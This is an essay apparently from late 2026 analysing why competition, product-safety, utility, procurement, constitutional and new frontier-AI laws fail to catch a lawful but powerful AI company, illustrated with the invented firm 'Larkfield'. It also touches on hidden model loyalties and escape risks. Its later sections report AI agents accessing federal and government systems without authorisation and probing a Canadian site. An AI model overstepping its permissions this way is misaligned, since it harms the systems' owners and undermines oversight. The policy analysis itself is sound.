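OpenAI's board tried to use its main power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff. The employees supported the chief executive that time, but they might oppose one in another case. Several told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

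If AI did most of the research, employees' threats to resign would matter much less, whichever side they took. Whoever controlled the models could keep the company running without the employees. A board that wanted to dismiss that person would first need to be sure it could take away their access to the models.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could help restrain a single executive. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it offers little protection if they agree with one another.

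Directors also depend on executives for information. Very few could inspect a model for a hidden loyalty themselves, and if they used the company's own AI to do it, that AI might share the fault. They would need auditors who report directly to them, and records of internal AI use that the chief executive can't edit. Cotra favours internal controls, verified by an outside body, that would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly retrain a model.

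A board can't stop a head of government, but it can make a secret partnership with one harder to arrange. If a change to a model's training needed approval from several directors, the security team and an outside auditor, a chief executive would need all of them to cooperate or stay silent. Any of them could report the plan, though the White House commitment doesn't make any public authority responsible for receiving such reports.

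## Why have institutions struggled to classify this power?

A public authority can investigate a company only on grounds that a law provides. These laws cover particular wrongs, such as fixing prices, selling faulty products or being a disloyal supplier, and an AI company can become very powerful without committing any of them.

Larkfield is an invented company that sells AI models in the United States and Europe. Its models read scans in hundreds of hospitals, help ministries decide benefit claims and sort intelligence for an army. None of these customers could replace Larkfield within a year. The company keeps its best model private and uses it for research, planning and advice on lobbying. It has about 30% of the market, three rivals sell models nearly as good as its public ones, and it breaks no law.

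### Competition law

Legislators wrote competition law to protect customers and rivals from companies that gain or keep control of a market unfairly. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolising a market, but a company may lawfully hold a monopoly that it won with a better product. EU law similarly allows a company to hold a dominant position but forbids it from abusing that position.

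The FTC or the European Commission could investigate if Larkfield bought a rival or made hospitals promise not to use other models. They can review a merger without evidence of wrongdoing. But Larkfield grew by winning contracts, and a company with 30% of a market is probably not dominant.

Competition authorities also work one market at a time. They would study hospital software separately from defense software and find competitors in both. Larkfield's influence comes partly from being in all these markets at once, so its chief executive can call the health minister and the defense minister on the same day. The concentration index that authorities use for mergers doesn't measure influence across markets.

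The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the Commission designate large platforms as "gatekeepers" and impose extra duties on them without proving any abuse. But it applies to listed services, such as search engines, app stores and cloud computing, and the original list did not include AI models as such.

### Product safety and liability

If Larkfield's software missed a tumour because of a defect, the patient could sue, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could order a recall. Regulators have experience with this kind of software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that by early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology.

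But Larkfield's models work well, which is why hospitals have come to rely on them. A safety regulator that pushed the company to improve its products would be doing its job, but might also make the hospitals more dependent on Larkfield. The regulator's file on the scan reader would contain nothing about the ministries, the army or the private model.

The EU's AI Act borrows heavily from product safety law and sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that this directs scrutiny to particular uses, after developers have already settled what their models can do and how they work, and gives much less attention to the concentration of power among those developers.

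### Public utility regulation

Governments regulate water and electricity companies as utilities because everyone needs the service and one network can usually supply it most cheaply. A utility commission can cap prices, make the company serve every customer and stop it from cutting people off without good reason. The utility category fits the hospitals' dependence on Larkfield better than any other existing category.

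A legislature would have to declare AI models a utility, though, and Larkfield could object that it has three rivals. A duty to serve everyone might also force the company to supply customers it has good reason to refuse. Because utility rules apply to the service a company sells, they wouldn't cover a model it keeps to itself.

For now, utility regulators deal with AI companies mainly as buyers of electricity. Marciniak describes Ohio's introduction of special tariffs that make data centres bear more of the financial risk of expanding the grid. Ohio's regulator could therefore open a case about Larkfield's power supply, but not about its models.

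### National security and procurement law

Procurement rules help governments buy fairly and get what they paid for, while security rules protect them from hostile or unreliable suppliers. Under these rules, the army could inspect Larkfield's security, enforce its contract or find another supplier. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon used this kind of law against a company that had refused its terms. Larkfield hasn't refused any of the army's terms, so the army has no reason to complain. Some officials would see the company's strength as a national asset.

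A government contract can even make a company harder to examine. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that trade secrecy and investigative privileges often shield the technology that companies sell to governments. For example, a ministry that uses face recognition on its own citizens and the company that supplies it may both not want the public to know how well it works.

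Export controls give governments more leverage over developers, but a new administration can drop them. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, writes that in January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of some advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. By mid-2026, the same administration had arranged government checks on frontier models before release because it was worried about cybersecurity. The checks were voluntary, their method was classified, and they would not cover a company's best model if the company never released it.

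### Constitutional rights and free speech

Constitutions mostly limit what governments may do. The US Bill of Rights seldom applies to private companies unless they act for the state. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Marciniak notes that not every business decision can be challenged under the Charter.

Suppose a ministry wrongly rejects a disabled man's benefit claim based on a recommendation from Larkfield's model. He can appeal against the ministry, and a court can order it to decide again. Larkfield would not usually be a party to the case. Even if Larkfield had updated the model in every ministry at once, the court would still consider only his claim.

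European data protection, consumer and labour laws do bind companies and protect some of the same rights. The AI Act also requires certain users of high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights. In this example, that duty would fall on the ministry, which knows much less about the model than Larkfield does.

Companies have constitutional rights that they can use against regulators. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. It draws on a 1990s case in which the programmer who wrote Snuffle, an encryption program, challenged a rule that required a licence to export it. A federal trial court agreed that his software was speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent, so the question is still open.

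Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing AI models if it includes proper procedural safeguards. A law that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A company's slow growth in influence is not an immediate threat, however serious it may become. The First Amendment also protects Larkfield's lobbying and political advertising, so Congress could not simply ban them.

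Administrative law may be a bigger obstacle for US agencies. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. An agency that stretched an old statute to regulate Larkfield's overall power would probably lose in court.

### International law

Treaties mainly bind states. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their digital legislation comply with international law by 2030 but, as Chesterman points out, only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

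A small country that depends on Larkfield could complain to the US government, but no international body could open a case against the company. In an earlier essay in Just Security, Chesterman noted that international organisations are poorly suited to dealing directly with companies and often strongly opposed to it. Many countries also have little part in existing agreements. The UN estimated in 2024 that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that about a hundred countries had joined none.

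| Legal category | Who could open a file | What would give them grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | FTC, US Justice Department, European Commission | A merger, an exclusive contract, abuse of dominance |
| Product safety and liability | FDA, European safety authorities, courts | A defective product or an injured patient |
| Utility regulation | Energy regulators | Larkfield's demand for electricity |
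| Security and procurement law | The army, auditors, export-control officials | A security failure, a broken contract, a restricted export |
| Constitutional rights | Courts | A citizen's claim against a ministry |
| Speech protections | Courts | Larkfield's own claim against a regulator |
| International law | Nobody, as regards the company | A dispute between governments |

Larkfield can keep growing while avoiding nearly everything in the right-hand column. If several of these things happened in the same month, several authorities would open separate files, and none would be responsible for combining them.

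### Why catastrophe rules leave power out

Rules on catastrophic risk look more promising because they apply to the developer and its models, however customers use them. But safety law often follows a disaster. Mark and Scher cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which the United States created in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Rules made after a disaster tend to address harm that someone can trace to an event.

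The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, developers should draw on a long list of examples when they identify the risks their models might pose. The list includes "risks from concentration of power", along with major accidents, environmental harm and child sexual abuse material.

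The code then names four risks that every developer has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Concentrated power is not among the systemic risks the code lists, so Larkfield would have to decide for itself whether it counts. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread widely. Analysts at different companies could seemingly reach opposite conclusions in good faith. Larkfield's might exclude power because the company's influence comes from contracts that any large software company might sign, and so isn't specific to advanced capabilities. Another company's might include it because the code treats irreversible harm, and harm that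 a few actors can cause, as signs of systemic risk.

If Larkfield kept power on the list, it would have to say how much was acceptable. Developers have to define measurable levels based on what a model can do for the four named risks, but they may write different criteria for other risks if such levels don't suit. Larkfield would in effect propose the limit on its own power, and the EU's AI Office would have to decide whether to object.

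The private model might escape most of this. The code requires a full risk assessment and a report to the AI Office before a developer puts a model on the market. A developer should make lighter checks throughout a model's life, but if Larkfield never sells its best model, it may never have to complete the full process.

The code's rules on incidents fit even less well. Developers have to report serious incidents, with the start and end dates, the harm, the victims and the chain of events. They have two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. A Larkfield employee who tried to report the company's growing power could not provide most of these details. The employee would struggle to say, for example, whether the incident began with the first hospital contract or the three-hundredth. Nobody has died, and Larkfield has not breached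 any EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which would also count as a serious incident.

### The companies' own frameworks

Frontier developers also publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the institutions relying on them, and one concerns AI that automates research.

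The research threshold is the most relevant to concentrated power, because it covers progress fast enough to cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". At that level, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with the models. Those controls might stop an executive from secretly misusing a model. But no threshold covers a company that becomes powerful by selling a good product to willing customers. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that it deals with other concerns elsewhere, for example in its rules for users.

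OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets all five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Larkfield's power is plausible, could have severe effects and might become irreversible. But there is no agreed way to measure it, and OpenAI could reasonably say that powerful suppliers are not new.

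In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. This category is relevant to political influence, but it covers a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour. A model that is poor at manipulation could still make a government dependent on its owner.

Companies have an obvious interest in not listing their own power as a danger, but they also have a practical reason to leave it out. Testers can measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon by giving it a set of tasks, but they can't measure power that way because power depends on what everyone else has. Larkfield's private model would give it a huge advantage if its rivals were two years behind but very little if ten companies had an equally good one, even though the model's test scores would be the same in both cases.

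The companies' choices have also influenced legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's and New York's frontier AI laws and for the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) later published a separate document applying parts of its framework to the Californian and European rules. Legislators had good reason to start from existing tests, but this meant they also started from the companies' view of which dangers mattered.

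### What scholars think has gone wrong

Chesterman argues that states' authority "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter most". Governments can regulate markets, control chip exports and impose heavy costs on companies. But the companies decide what to build, how fast, which safeguards to add and when to release it. A government could shut down Larkfield's data centres, yet it has no ordinary way to influence the company's decision to keep its best model private.

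Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues blame an "analogy trap", in which regulators treat AI as something familiar, such as a product, a platform or infrastructure, because this lets them use rules they already have. Each comparison is partly right but leaves something out. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe similar confusion over bitcoin, which US authorities treat as property for tax purposes and as a commodity in financial regulation.

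The bitcoin example also weakens their argument a little, because the United States taxes bitcoin and punishes fraud involving it without having settled what it is. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. That might help if AI systems came to act independently of their owners, but it suits Larkfield badly, because its models do what the company wants and its executives are the people to hold responsible.

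Veitch makes the most radical claim, that AI is producing a power the law can't sort into legal or illegal, which he calls "a-legality". In his account, it begins with "venture legalism", in which companies take financial risks within the law, or in its gaps, in the hope of very large returns. Later, AI systems that act on their own fit no legal category. The second stage seems doubtful while every important system has an owner, because legislators can make a company answer for what its AI does, much as employers answer for their staff. The first stage describes Larkfield fairly well, because each of its actions is easy to classify as legal and no authority has to judge their combined effect.

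Marciniak offers a more practical test. A company's power becomes a form of private government, and most threatens people's rights, when four conditions coincide:

- people need the service to take part in economic or social life
- the provider is hard to replace
- its decisions are opaque
- nobody can get them effectively reviewed

Larkfield meets the second condition, and it meets the first for patients and benefit claimants. Whether it meets the other two depends on its contracts and on how much it tells its customers. A company can meet this test without dominating any market or doing anything wrong, which is an advantage. But the test is a scholar's proposal, and no authority is responsible for applying it.

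### A study of strain in six arrangements

Rost compared six existing arrangements, five that deal with AI and one, nuclear inspections, that people often propose as a model for it. He rated each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions from political theory:

- legitimacy: the public gets reasons it could accept
- accountability: someone independent can demand explanations and impose consequences
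- corrigibility: outsiders can correct or stop the AI system
- non-domination: the people affected can effectively challenge decisions
- subsidiarity: the lowest level of authority able to handle a decision makes it
- institutional resilience: the arrangement still works when part of it breaks down

| Arrangement | Strained | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Software that advises US courts on sentencing | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | None |
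| FDA rules for medical AI | Resilience | None |
| EU AI Act | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | None |
| International nuclear inspections | Corrigibility, non-domination | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models | Legitimacy, non-domination, resilience | Corrigibility |
| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | Corrigibility, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination, resilience |

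Non-domination is the dimension closest to the complaint about private power, and only the FDA's rules were adequate on it. In the United States, Larkfield's hospital software would fall under these relatively strong rules, but its private model would fall mostly under voluntary commitments, the weakest of the six regimes. The company would therefore face the least outside control over its private model, which is also the one outsiders know least about.

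Rost made all 36 ratings alone, using a framework he had developed, and says another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline cases. The study can't show why voluntary commitments did so badly. Frontier models may be too capable for outsiders to oversee, or the commitments may be weak simply because they are voluntary. Rost considers the second explanation at least as plausible. If it is right, legislators could fix much of the problem with ordinary legal duties.

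### Is existing law enough?

Weak enforcement may be part of the problem. In a *Just Security* essay written before the EU adopted the AI Act, Chesterman argued that most laws can govern most uses of AI most of the time, though he accepted that there were gaps to fill. One could extend his argument to say that authorities should use the powers they have before asking for new ones.

There is good evidence that institutions haven't struggled to classify this power. US and British competition authorities examined the cloud companies' deals with AI developers and did little about them. Rost notes that by early 2025 only three of the EU's 27 member states had designated both national authorities the AI Act requires. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter complained in July 2025 that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and they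 wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not use its powers under the Act to demand information, get access to general-purpose models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. It is too early to call those powers inadequate.

China's experience suggests that a determined government doesn't need a new legal category. Chesterman recounts that China's campaign against large technology companies between 2020 and 2023 wiped trillions of dollars off their value and led to Alibaba's division into six units. He doubts that Washington or Brussels would accept such costs. Courts in the United States and Europe would also make such a campaign much harder, which is a protection worth having.

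The weakness of the enforcement argument is that Larkfield breaks no law, so even prosecutors with unlimited staff would have nothing to prosecute. Real companies may be less careful, so better enforcement would catch some of them. Stricter merger control could also slow the growth of others that had done nothing wrong.

Competition law could do a great deal to limit the companies' power if that power comes mainly from exclusive deals and from owning stakes in rivals, but much less if it comes mainly from better models, lobbying and customers who can't easily leave. Both kinds of power have been common in the industry so far.

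Legislators can regulate a company because of its position, before it has done anything wrong, as they did with the Digital Markets Act and the special rules for very large banks. Neither was meant for a company that supplies hospitals, ministries and an army while keeping its best model for its own use.

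## What would set off government action under the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026?

In 2025 and 2026, legislators in Europe and the United States turned to rules specifically for frontier developers. These rules would clearly cover Larkfield, the invented AI supplier, to which older laws barely applied. Most use a size threshold to decide which companies must comply. To act against a company, officials also need a reason, such as a broken duty or a model that threatens serious harm.

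### Who has to comply

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would use a developer's investment in AI research as a criterion, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

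The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to what the model can do. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning.

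The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. One criterion is reach, and the Act presumes a large effect on the European market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. None of the other rules comes as close to measuring dependence. But designation only adds safety duties, which don't make customers less dependent on the model.

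| Rule and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Who decides | What they have to show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act. In force; the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | European Commission | For coverage, nothing beyond the threshold, unless the developer rebuts the presumption. For a fine, a breach of duty | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
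| California SB 53. In force since January 2026 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A court, if the attorney general sues | A broken duty, such as a missing report or a breach of the developer's own published framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act. Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | A court, if the attorney general sues; a new state office oversees developers | A broken duty | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
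| FRONTIER Act. Introduced on 23 July 2026; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted | Large investment in AI research, with duties that rise with the developer's size | Federal authorities, relying on licensed independent evaluators | Whether the developer meets national standards | Audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments |
| Anthropic's draft bill. Not introduced; Anthropic has promised changes | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The department's own case that the model poses such a risk | An order blocking the model's release or use |

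The state penalties are small compared with the companies' revenue. At the rate Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026, a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of revenue. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be roughly $2 billion.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, lists Illinois's SB 315 beside the Californian and New York laws as an attempt to govern frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the strictest state proposals had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it pointed out that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. A law like that stops a careless company from falling below the others'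 standards, but it changes little for a company that already complies.

### How Anthropic's draft would block a model

Only Anthropic's draft centres on stopping a dangerous model. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, after the company circulated it among members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft put a framework it had promoted since June into legal form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

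The process would begin with independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on what they found. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. To block the model, the department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's.

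The case must involve a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A model that would help thieves steal $900 million would fall short of the damage threshold. A model that could help a group build a biological weapon within three years might not qualify either, because a judge could decide that three years away isn't imminent.

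The court would then decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Ordinarily, judges often give weight to an agency's expertise, especially on security, as the appeals court in Washington did when it accepted the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Under the draft, judges would have to weigh the technical evidence for themselves and consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.

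### What the critics objected to

Safety advocates had expected a tougher draft from Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft requires the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. A judge could still consider both harms, but the wording would favor the developer.

Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them and set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects self-certified evaluators to compete on price and on how little they bother the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If so, a lenient evaluator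 would weaken the government's court case.

Hashim also calls the draft rigid because it does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. If the risks changed, Congress would have to pass another law. But he considers the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

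Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion, left out some of what the company wanted, and needed work in parts. He wrote that the casualty and damage thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended a "meaningful standard" in court because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power.

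Cimino also wrote that the draft would leave the government's other national security powers and export controls in place. That is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account, in which no other agency or official could suspend a model. The revised wording will need to make clear which account is right.

### Why make the government prove its case?

Anthropic had reason to fear an unchecked government power to block models, because in August 2026 a federal judge found that the government had punished the company for criticising the government. An administration that could block a model on its own authority could use the threat to win a contract dispute, or to make a chatbot more flattering about the president. Requiring the government to show evidence to a judge first would make such threats less credible.

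The independence of the officials who would prepare the evidence also matters. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The same department would bring cases under Anthropic's draft. If political staff can influence the department's technical judgments, a court that defers to those judgments would not provide any protection.

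Judicial review could help a law that lets officials block AI models survive a First Amendment challenge. A developer could probably get such a law struck down if it didn't provide for a prompt court hearing.

Proof takes time, and some harms are irreversible. Suppose a month-long block would cost a developer and its customers $200 million, and a disaster would cost $20 billion. Blocking the model would be worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeded 1%. A judge who required a disaster to be more likely than not would wait until the chance exceeded 50%. But if officials blocked every model with a 1% chance of disaster, about 99 of every 100 blocked models would have done no harm, and the companies would have good reason to object.

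A lot depends on what the government has to prove, because showing that a serious risk exists is much easier than showing that the harm will probably happen. The draft refers to a foreseeable and imminent "risk", which allows a court to require only proof of a serious risk, but a cautious judge might require proof that the harm is probable.

Cimino compared the draft to the law on urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz points out that this law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants officials to be able to take a model offline immediately and argue about it afterwards. He thinks they already do this informally, and cites their handling of Anthropic's Fable 5. He also thinks a formal power with a quick appeal would do less damage to America's relations with its allies.

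A temporary block followed by a prompt hearing would address much of both sides' concern. The block would be easiest to justify before a model's release, when a week's delay would do little harm. Blocking a model that hospitals already use could endanger patients. A court order also cannot recall copies of a model once its developer has published the weights.

### Preemption

The federal bills would also determine whether states can act, because a federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. According to Hashim, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft treat preemption in mostly similar ways. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but not child safety laws.

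Preemption has been central to the bargaining in Congress. LawAI writes that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried for months to find a Democrat who would support an AI bill that preempted state laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Their negotiations produced a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act is a narrower bill drawn from that draft.

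Supporters want to avoid having different rules in each state. Some rules already differ. California generally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York will allow 72 hours. A company can meet the shorter deadline everywhere, but complying with fifty different audit systems would be much harder.

*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Critics thought Anthropic's own draft did not meet that standard. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law.

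Cimino answered that preemption should be narrow and that he would rewrite language that was "not precise enough". He wants states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He noted that federal law already displaces state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. In both fields, though, a federal agency can tighten its standards as it learns more. Anthropic's draft does not give the Commerce Department that power.

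Preemption also affects how governments could respond to concentrated power. If states are free to legislate, one might try a new kind of trigger for government action, and others could copy it if it worked. A broad federal preemption law would leave such experiments to Congress.

### From a voluntary accord to compulsory reports

The announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities helped prompt the federal legislation of 2026. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that it had motivated her to support a bill. She and Obernolte circulated their discussion draft in June, and the FRONTIER Act followed in July.

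Over the summer, AI agents did things their developers had not authorised, and employees of AI companies warned publicly of disaster. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed two federal websites without being noticed.

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He suggested that about ten people would oversee the whole effort.

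No law required the companies to keep these promises. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the text said it "may make sense" to turn them into laws over time, but that the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them. Amodei, who signed the accord, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

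The voluntary approach to incidents lasted ten days, until the White House declared on 9 October that reporting them was mandatory. The declaration followed Anthropic's disclosure to the government that one of its models had used government systems without authorisation. Every AI company now had to explain security incidents to federal agencies and fix the causes, according to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026). But the administration did not specify any penalties. A president generally needs a statute to fine private companies, so compliance may depend on the companies wanting to keep government contracts and goodwill.

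More reports of agents misbehaving came within days. According to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the AI research firm Transluce said that agents had tried and failed to break into a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but the firm was not confident that OpenAI was responsible this time. Canada found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

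The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that disclosed critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The aim was to make companies more willing to report. A company that expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet, particularly when outsiders are unlikely to discover the incident. But if disclosure always brings leniency, the company has less reason to prevent the incident.

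In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards and will aim to hold its first board committee review. Stan (2026) explains in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon during the dispute over Claude.

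### Incidents as a cause of action

The change on 9 October is the best evidence in this sequence for the view that governments act when something goes wrong in public. The administration had just chosen a voluntary system, and one reported incident seems to have pushed it towards a compulsory one in less than two weeks.

The accord itself is harder to attribute to incidents. Trump called the meeting five weeks before congressional elections, when data centres were unpopular in both parties and employees' warnings were in the news, so nobody can say how much the incidents contributed.

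Nobody was killed or injured in the incidents involving American government systems, so they would have fallen far short of the 50-casualty threshold, and apparently of the $1 billion one too. They probably wouldn't have counted as critical safety incidents under California's SB 53 either. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although developers must also report a model that deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

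Federal officials therefore reacted to much less harm than these laws and bills treat as catastrophic. Trahan reacted to a capability that Anthropic had announced, before it had caused any known disaster. Each case involved an event that somebody could date, describe and put in a headline. An intrusion into a government network is also an obvious offence against the officials who have to respond to it.

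When a government reacts to a visible incident, officials know what to investigate, companies can learn from one another's mistakes, and the public can see why the government is acting. But the incident also influences what officials ask about. After the intrusion in October, the White House asked for reports of further security incidents and did not ask which agencies had come to rely on Anthropic or what the company was doing with its unreleased models.

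Such a system also depends on someone noticing the incident. OpenAI missed its agents' activity on two federal websites. An outside firm spotted the attempts in Canada but could not determine who was responsible.

### Running Larkfield through the triggers

As before, Larkfield breaks no law and keeps its best model for its own use. In this example, its revenue is also well above $500 million, and it uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train its largest models.

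In Europe, Larkfield crosses the computing threshold at once, so it has to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the models it sells and report serious incidents. The Commission might also count its business customers, but that would add no duties for those models. As long as Larkfield complies, the Commission has no ground for a fine.

Larkfield also meets California's size thresholds, so it has to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The requirement to send summaries is one of the few duties that apply to its private model. But Californian law defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries or property damage from a single incident, so Larkfield need not report that it uses the model to plan its lobbying. The law also protects certain employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but an engineer who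 complained only about the company's influence would probably not qualify. Larkfield would face much the same duties in New York from January, and an Illinois law on frontier AI is unlikely to treat lawful growth very differently.

The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly cover a developer as large as Larkfield. Licensed evaluators would audit the company for catastrophic risk, and it would report safety incidents under national standards. A good audit might reveal a great deal about Larkfield's models, but it would not give the government a reason to limit the company's share of hospital contracts.

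The result is clearest under Anthropic's draft. Suppose that Larkfield's price increases cost its hospitals an extra $1 billion over three years. That would meet the draft's monetary threshold, but a price increase isn't one of the risks it lists, such as a biological weapon, an escaped model or a cyberattack. The Commerce Department would therefore lose in court, even if the judge agreed that the hospitals had no realistic alternative. The draft's provisions on automated AI research might give evaluators more access to the private model, but the department could still block it only if there were an imminent risk of a listed kind.

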